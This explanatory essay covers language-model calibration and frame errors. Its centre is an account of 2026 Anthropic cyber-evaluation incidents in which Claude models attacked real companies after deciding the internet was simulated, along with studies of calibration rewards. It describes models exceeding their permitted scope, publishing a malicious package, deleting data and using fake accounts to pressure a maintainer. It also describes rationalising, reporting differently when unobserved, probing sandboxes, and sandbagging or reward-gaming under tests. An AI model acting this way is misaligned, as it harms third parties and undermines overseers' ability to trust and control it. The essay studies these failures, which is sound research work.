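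Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model and the best reasoning model tested, scored 42.8% on the benchmark's measure of consistency. This score can't be compared directly with the accuracy drops in the medical study. After further experiments on three other reasoning tasks, *MixRea* attributes the failures mainly to the models' limited ability to combine information from several sources.

### Memory, inattention or a charitable reading

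These failures have at least three possible causes. The model may repeat a remembered answer, overlook the detail, or treat the detail as the user's mistake and answer the question they seem to have meant.

Memory is the weakest explanation for why models accept false presuppositions. A model is unlikely to have memorised the size of "London, capital of France", and remembering that Paris is the capital should lead it to object. Memory is a more plausible explanation for errors on altered puzzles, because the original solutions are widely published. Researchers could test this by making the same change to familiar questions and to new ones written after the model's training. If accuracy falls equally on both, memory isn't the main cause. The medical study used existing exam questions, so its results can't distinguish memory from a habit of choosing the best match.

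If inattention is the cause, a model should get the fact right once something directs its attention to it. Minerva fits this well, because it gave the right name for nearly every fact when the question asked for it. So does GPT-4o, which often accepted false claims about parties whose positions it had stated correctly when asked. But inattention can't explain cases where the model mentions the problem in its reasoning, as Mythos 5.1 did on MASK.

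The charitable reading, that the model answers the question the user probably meant, is a plausible explanation for some of the Minerva results. Someone who asks for the population of "London, capital of France" may well want the population of London, and a helpful person might just give it. The explanation works less well for "Why does silver have the chemical symbol Au?", which has no good answer until someone points out that Au is gold. It also can't explain confident answers about things that don't exist, because there is often no similar question the user could have meant. Nor does it apply to the medical study, where the right answer was on the list and the question contained no mistake to overlook.

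Even when the charitable reading is correct, it doesn't justify leaving the error unmentioned. A model that suspects a slip can answer the question and briefly add that Paris is the capital, so the user can say which city they meant.

Researchers could help separate charity from inattention by adding to the prompt that the wording is exactly as intended, without pointing to the disputed detail. A model that had noticed the oddity but treated it as a mistake should now object, while one that had overlooked it would have little reason to change its answer. The addition might also make a model read more carefully, so researchers would need to check its reasoning on the original prompt for any mention of the oddity. Davide and Collovà didn't run this test.

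These questions are all short, and the false assumption or changed detail is usually in the prompt itself. An agent's frame can be harder to identify because it may depend on many observations and last through a long task, as it did for the Claude models that mistook the real internet for a simulation.

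## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises. A model receives a made-up scenario and has to retrieve secret text, the "flag", from a machine on a simulated network. In four exercises in 2026, the model had no internet access according to the prompt, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models reached the real internet, mistook what they found there for part of the exercise, and broke into real organisations' systems.

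Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents on July 30. Anthropic added the fourth on September 9, after a wider search of its records. The four incidents cover seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. One outside company built all the exercises, and none of the prompts stated which systems were off limits.

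Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, because it expected a simulated employee to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched the internet for it, decided that the neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants' exercises, and broke into one of them. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

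Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag at the fictional company, but it found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also entered a third party's machine, which it took for part of the exercise. Its written reasoning never described the environment as simulated, but 87% of the passages treated the attacks as aimed at systems related to the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone else.

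Mythos 5 and the research model concluded that the internet they had access to was a simulation. The Opus models instead assumed that anything they could reach was a permitted target.

### Anthropic's change of view

In its July account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic wrote that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones because they had been told something false about their surroundings. It also noted with some optimism that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

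A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the set-up, but it also faulted the models themselves for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and treats them as misalignment. It defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify one's own actions.

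Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to verbalized confidence.

For the later assessment, the researchers interrupted recorded runs with questions, examined the models' activations, and used resampling (rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the text). They studied the first three incidents in depth and the fourth only preliminarily. Other language models graded most of the replies, so differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute percentages. Anthropic has given the independent evaluator METR access to the transcripts and to Anthropic staff, but METR had published no findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

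### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 briefly got it right. When it found that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it added that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. But it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates and took the year shown on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

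The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. The mistake about the year may reflect a poor self-model. A model is used some time after its training data ends, so an accurate self-model would predict a current date later than the training cutoff.

After that, Mythos 5 never seriously reconsidered the question. When security companies' automatic scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

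To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run (the result of a command or web request) without the preceding context. They asked the copies whether each output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question in the other 27%.

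The two measures aren't equivalent, because the copies had to give a judgement while the acting model could keep working without comment. It may therefore have judged some cases correctly without saying so. But even if it had recognised all of the 27% of cases where it said nothing as real, its total of correct judgements would be only 28%.

The copies also hadn't read the false claim about internet access. That claim could justify a different overall conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the acting model almost never acknowledged evidence against its view. A person can admit that a certificate looks genuine and still think, on balance, that the exercise is simulated.

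The timing is also suspicious, because the model was less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems after it had seen far more of the real internet. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers just after it committed to publishing the package, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400.

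The decline wasn't steady. The system twice condensed the earlier transcript to save space. After the second time, the share jumped from near zero to about 40%, then settled around 30%, possibly because the condensed version dropped some of the model's own arguments that it was in a simulation. If so, those arguments had done much to sustain its belief.

Without new evidence, Mythos 5 also lowered its estimate of how likely the target was to be real. When the researchers first asked, it answered 5%. They then pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. This made the 5% awkward, and the model called it a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% to 2%, or less.

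Whenever the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it fell back on saying the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit what it was doing. In a calibration test, 5% and 1% would be two forecasts to compare with the outcome. Here the forecast depended on what the model would have had to do if it had stuck to 5%.

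### Cues, plain statements and reminders

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation was driving its behaviour. They edited the transcript to make the environment look more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the realistic cues raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, whichever cues it saw.

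A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica worked much better. When the edited output included this statement, Mythos 5 never continued on its original route to publishing the package, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder contained no information about whether the internet was real.

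| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 |
| No reminder | 0 |

The model understood the limit and could obey it, but after three turns of its own activity the reminder had lost more than half its effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. Anthropic suspects that momentum also affected how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence. In Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment, something similar may have happened to the Sonnet agents, whose confidence rose even on repairs that would fail.

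### The perfect replica

The internal research model was much more careful. After losing its target, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Some results, such as a certificate that exactly matched the published one, suggested that it was, though others, such as an implausibly fast reply, seemed to suggest a simulation. The model concluded that the whole exercise was running inside a "HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet, set in the future.

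The research model's reading of the results was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's. Separate copies classified 66% of the observations from this period as evidence of the real internet. The acting model had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the research model was explicitly weighing the question at the time. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated.

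Bayes' rule shows why the replica idea is so hard to dislodge. It gives the odds that the internet is real after an observation $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{real})}{P(E\mid \text{simulated})}$$

Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability to being in a simulation, because its prompt says it is in one. It then receives a genuine certificate, which the real internet would always produce and an ordinary simulation would produce one time in ten. The odds that the internet is real rise from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of 34%. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises the probability to 84%.

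Now suppose the simulation is a perfect replica. It would produce a genuine certificate every time, just as the real internet would, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability of "real" stays at 5%. It will still be 5% after a thousand more observations, because both hypotheses predict all of them equally well.

A model can rationally consider such a hypothesis, but evidence that can't count against it can't support it either, so it has to be plausible from the start. The prompt made some kind of simulation likely, which is a much weaker claim than that somebody had copied the entire internet. If the model splits its 95% probability of a simulation into 94% for an ordinary simulation and 1% for a perfect replica, then after three genuine certificates the probabilities are about 2% for the ordinary simulation, 16% for the replica and 82% for the real internet.

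Whenever the evidence rules out a simple simulation, the model imagines a more realistic one and mistakenly keeps all of its earlier 95% confidence that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 did this when it found a number of real internet domains and concluded that it was in a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

The research model also used the replica idea inconsistently. A perfect replica would have no glitches, such as replies that return too quickly, so any glitch is evidence against one. While deliberating, the model treated glitches as signs of a simulation. Once it had settled on the replica, it also treated realistic details as signs of a faithful copy, so both kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion until it recognised the real company's name.

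The example assumes that the observations are independent, but a simulation that can fake one certificate can probably fake the next. A careful model would therefore update more slowly than in the example, though it would still have to update in the right direction.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 generally recognised that its target was real. Its reasoning referred to a real website and to "real app users". When the researchers asked during the attack whether the target was a real company, it said yes in 89% of its replies and was unsure in the rest. But in 75% of its replies it also said that it was authorised to access the system.

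Although no one had told it so, the model usually explained that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, since the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. When the researchers replayed key moments, its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or whether the model had permission only 1.5% of the time.

When the researchers asked one further question, about who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. In one exchange it first put the chance that it was authorised at 95%, then said it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a real system.

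The resampling results fit this account. Evidence about permission made a difference, but evidence that the company was real did not, because the model already had that information.

| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data (%) | Went further, e.g. changed data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 21 |
| Record showing a years-old business | 50 | 17 |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 21 | 2 |
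| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 | 0 |

Of the three models that Anthropic studied in depth, Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of frame-blindness. It had the evidence it needed, and it could reason correctly about permission as soon as someone raised the subject. The research model fits the definition less well because it considered that its frame might be wrong, but then weighed the evidence badly. Mythos 5 is in between because it considered the possibility for a step or two, then worked for hundreds of steps as if it had settled the matter.

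When the researchers gave Opus 4.7 a list of what the system might be, it assigned an average probability of 25% to a real company unconnected with the exercise. A 25% chance of attacking an innocent company is hard to reconcile with being 95% sure of permission. This also parallels the fault-tree experiments, because Opus 4.7 seems to have given the possibility serious weight only once it was on the list.

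### Honest error or rationalisation?

Mythos 5 might have sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, or it might have used the idea as an excuse to keep going. The experiments support parts of both accounts.

The model's response to the plain statement suggests that it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. If it hadn't cared whether its targets were real, it would have had no reason to give up its original route or look for a simulated one. Anthropic also found no sign that the model tried to hide its actions, or that it was explicitly aware, in its reasoning, of being misleading.

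The research model's behaviour also depended on its stated belief. The researchers replayed the run from the point where it had recognised a real company, and supplied the first sentence of its reasoning. The model backed off in every replay that began with a sentence stating that the situation was real, and in none that began with one stating that the internet was simulated.

Without any inserted sentence, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had found reassuring in July, was therefore partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions before it was more likely than not to have stopped. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely.

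Several results point to rationalisation. Mythos 5 was most willing to acknowledge real-world harm around the time it chose the harmful plan, so the thought was available to it when it made that choice. Its answers also depended on who would read them, which shouldn't happen if it was honestly reporting a belief. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

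The experiment with realistic cues is less damning than it looks, because the graders counted any statement that the target might be real, even a hedge. If the cues raised the model's estimate from 1% to 10%, nearly all its replies could have begun to mention that possibility even though the estimate was still too low to make it stop. But a model that proceeds with a 10% chance of attacking real people is still reckless, even if it sincerely believes the target is probably simulated.

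The researchers used two tools to look for hidden doubts in the activations. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real.

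These results are only weak evidence of concealed knowledge. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the autoencoder sometimes produces false descriptions. Among the model's answers that called the situation harmless and simulated, the autoencoder also described about 4% in terms such as "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic points out, that may just be an accurate description of the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

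The research model allows a slightly better comparison, though it rests on only ten cases. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew that its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those 225 it then carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these 210 replies, and in none of the replies where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

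It is well established that the models read the evidence in a biased way and were willing to risk real harm. It is much less clear whether either model secretly knew that the internet was real. A model can rationalise without knowing the truth, because it can stop examining a convenient belief before learning that the belief is false.

The models may have adopted the convenient belief that the internet was simulated partly because they had no way to quit the task. The researchers reran the research model with an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It quit within four turns in every replay that started when it lost its target, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started from the later point where it had deliberated about whether the internet was real. Without that option, even unambiguous evidence only led it to look for another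 target that might be simulated.

### A false prompt and a belief that is usually true

Anthropic pointed out in its first account that the prompt was false, and its later account doesn't change that. The models had been told they had no internet access, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic website didn't prove that they were on the real internet. A person given the same assurance by an employer might also have explained away the first few oddities.

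That defence gets weaker as the run goes on. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money to pay for the number. Even in July, Anthropic thought that a human participant would probably have realised by that point in the run that this was no longer just an exercise. The defence also doesn't cover Opus 4.7, which had already worked out that its target was real.

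A separate incident suggests that a model can mistake the real internet for a simulation without being told anything false about its access. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise of its own. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it used fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but still mistook the developers there for part of the test, which allowed it to continue.

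Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a model finds a working connection. The statement that it has no access would then be false and give it no guidance.

The other defence is that "this is simulated" is usually true, because many of the environments in which developers train and test models are simulations. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 training tasks are simulated. A model that ignores the evidence and always states 99.9% confidence that its task is simulated is perfectly calibrated on those tasks. If it keeps doing this with real users, it will be 99.9% confident in a false claim.

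Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilding AISI's exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. This time it was right, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

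This advice makes sense because a model can reach a correct conclusion by a bad method. If it would have called the situation simulated whatever it saw, being right in the test doesn't show that it can tell a simulation from the real internet.

### Newer models

Anthropic tested several of its models in new simulated exercises. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task was outside the permitted scope. In another, the model couldn't finish an ordinary programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox (a closed-off environment). A third set of scenarios measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (none) to 10.

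| Model | Severely harmful act in the flag exercise (% of runs) | Tried to leave the sandbox (% of runs) | Biased reasoning (median score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 1 |

The two newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are clearly better than Mythos 5. But in the flag exercise they did no better than Opus 4.7, so some of the apparent progress comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, an unusually bad model.

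Biased reasoning can't fully explain the harm. Mythos 5 scored slightly better than Opus 4.7 on the measure of biased reasoning but was nearly four times as likely to do something severely harmful. The two measures come from different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that recklessness is a separate factor. The newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to take severe actions when they did.

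In every run of the flag exercise in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had concluded that something was fake. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people or companies it met for bots or actors, as it had in AISI's exercise.

The researchers also had the newer models continue the original transcripts from just before the harmful steps. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the next step in about 75% to 85% of replays of all three incidents, compared with 23% for Mythos 5 and 17% for Opus 4.7, each in its own transcript. Opus 5 always declined in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the research model's.

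When asked, both newer models nearly always said that the reasoning in the transcripts was biased. They were judging another model's work, though, and may be less forthcoming about bias in their own.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic checked whether the biased reasoning came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It found mild forms of it in about 2% to 4% of practice episodes. The most common was the argument that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. The rate didn't rise during training, though it should have if the rewards had reinforced the habit. For Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%.

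The excuse that a situation wasn't real was rarer. Mythos 5 used it to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its practice episodes. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". These cases were concentrated in computer tasks whose faults made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that the websites were fake, but it was practising treating that as permission to do anything. The habit became less common during training, though it remained more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

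A decision late in development probably made things worse. Anthropic had built some practice tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, the alignment tests showed only a small difference, and Anthropic released that version. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

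A later experiment supports this. Training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks lowered its average biased-reasoning score from about 5.2 to about 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1. Practice at giving up seems to have made the model less inclined to argue its way around an obstacle. Still, Anthropic found no single root cause and can't fully explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

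### Suspecting a test

Models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research shows that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports more broadly that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

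A model that suspects it is being tested thinks, as Mythos 5 mistakenly did, that its situation isn't what it seems, but the suspicion can have the opposite effect on its behavior. A model may behave worse if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise and concludes that nobody can get hurt, but better if it thinks someone is grading its character. O'Brien describes models that present themselves as safer during a test or deliberately score below their ability.

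A model's suspicion that it is being tested is informative only if it is rarer in real use than in tests. If a model suspected a test in 90% of tests and 90% of conversations with real users, its AUROC as a test detector would be 0.5. The better a model can tell tests from real use, the less its good behaviour in tests may reveal about its behaviour elsewhere.

The same problem makes the improvement in newer models harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Anthropic's flag exercise gives some support to the training explanation, because the newer models were less likely to do severe harm even when they had concluded that the environment was fake. But a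 model that recognises a test of its hacking ability may not realise that the test also measures its restraint, and the results don't separate models that realised this from those that didn't.

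## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

When Anthropic rewarded a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 for accepting failure, the copy's reasoning became less biased. Changing the reward can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model practises on questions with known answers and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

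Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. The reward is 0.99 for a right answer at 90% confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, and −0.01 for a wrong answer at 10%.

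If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the average reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. That expected reward is $p^2$, so the model does best by also choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but its reward would be 0. Any answer with some chance of being correct earns more on average if the stated confidence is accurate.

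This depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were twice as large, a model that reported its confidence honestly would receive an average reward of $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model would then get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer to every question it would probably fail.

The reward also creates a weaker incentive to improve on questions the model nearly always fails. Raising the chance of answering correctly from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary scheme.

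### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

Forecasting tournaments often use a logarithmic score, which also makes honesty the best policy. As a penalty, it costs $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right (%) | Average reward, squared penalty | Average reward, logarithmic penalty |
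|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns about −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0. A deliberately wrong answer therefore earns a higher reward on average whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

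With the logarithmic penalty, a larger bonus for right answers shrinks the problem but can't remove it. The reward keeps rising with $p$ only if the bonus is at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, both at confidence $p$. This difference is $1-2p$ for the squared penalty, which never exceeds 1, but $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ for the logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In practice, a bonus of 5 would leave the problem only on questions where the model's best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right.

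Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. With the squared penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

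The game was designed to be uncertain, and the prompt described the loophole. With the logarithmic penalty on ordinary questions, the model didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared penalty.

Rewarding calibration alone is riskier than rewarding it together with correctness. A model trained only on the Brier penalty soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

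### What RLCR changed

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight base model. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had often removed one or both of the relevant ones, leaving the evidence incomplete. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence.

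One comparison used the ordinary reward. Another added a second 7B model that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The researchers trained this second model in two ways, and the table shows the version that was better calibrated on HotpotQA. "Elsewhere" is the average over other kinds of tests, six after training on HotpotQA and five after training on mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
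|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary reward and checker | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: none (base model) | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: ordinary reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
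| Mathematics: ordinary reward and checker | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was nearly 100% for every answer, so its calibration error of 0.37 is the share of questions it got wrong. That is lower than the base model's 0.53, but only because accuracy rose. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

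RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the trained subjects and greatly improved calibration. In mathematics, though, the checker had the same calibration error as RLCR and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's advantages over the checker there are that it doesn't need a second model and that its confidence stayed more accurate on other subjects.

The researchers improved the mathematics version by first training it on 500 written analyses of uncertainty from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

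The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Giving the model half a point for "I don't know" worked much less well, with a calibration error of 0.31. With that reward, a model learns whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but not whether it is 60% or 95%.

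RLCR also worked on two other small models, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3-8B, though less well on Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, the calibration error for OLMo-2 7B was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the ordinary reward. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the ordinary reward.

### Cheaper repairs

Kadavath and colleagues used temperature scaling to recalibrate a post-trained model. In this method, a developer collects questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on, then finds the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit the results. Platt scaling, a related method, can also shift all the confidences up or down, so it can correct a model that is consistently too confident or too cautious.

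Neither method changes the order of the confidences (unless Platt scaling reverses it), so neither improves AUROC. If a model states 100% confidence in every answer and is right 63% of the time, the best possible rescaling turns every 100% into 63%. RLCR can do more because it trains the model to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

Temperature scaling usually needs an answer key. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) proposes SECL, a method that doesn't. It uses P(True), the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct. Since models tend to affirm whatever answer they are given, SECL compares P(True) for the model's answer with P(True) for several alternatives. When the kind of question seems to change, SECL uses 50 questions to make small updates to the model, which move its stated confidence towards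 the result of this comparison.

On a stream of 2,000 questions from four tests, SECL cut the calibration error of four small models by 56% to 78%.

| Model | Calibration error before → after | Brier score before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.292 → 0.241 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.258 → 0.222 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.314 → 0.254 | 0.56 → 0.55 |
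| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.275 → 0.251 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

The Brier scores are less impressive, because three of the four ended up close to 0.25, the score for always stating 50%. Discrimination also got worse in three models. Using the P(True) comparison directly gave a better Brier score for every model except Gemma, though it takes more computation per question.

Hedna and colleagues report that temperature and Platt scaling reached a lower calibration error than SECL, but they object that these methods compressed a Llama model's confidence into the range from 44% to 56%. The narrow range may be due more to the model than to the scaling. The smaller Llama model's original confidence had an AUROC of 0.51, so it held almost no information about which answers were right, and well-calibrated scores based on it should fall in a narrow range.

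SECL also depends on the quality of the signal it learns from. When agreement between repeated samples replaced P(True) as that signal, the calibration error rose to 0.432, two and a half times the error without any adjustment.

Developers can also repair a model after ordinary reinforcement learning by training it to imitate good answers, as *Know When You're Wrong* did with Qwen3 4B. Training on the solutions supplied with a dataset lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions the model had written raised it to 94.6%. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks used for testing, so the improvement might not carry over to other tasks.

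### Confidence that follows the evidence

In all these methods, each question comes with a fixed set of information. A doctor's chance of a correct diagnosis changes as test results arrive, and the doctor's confidence should change with it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, October 2026) introduced SuffiCE, which trains a model's in-advance confidence to change as new information arrives.

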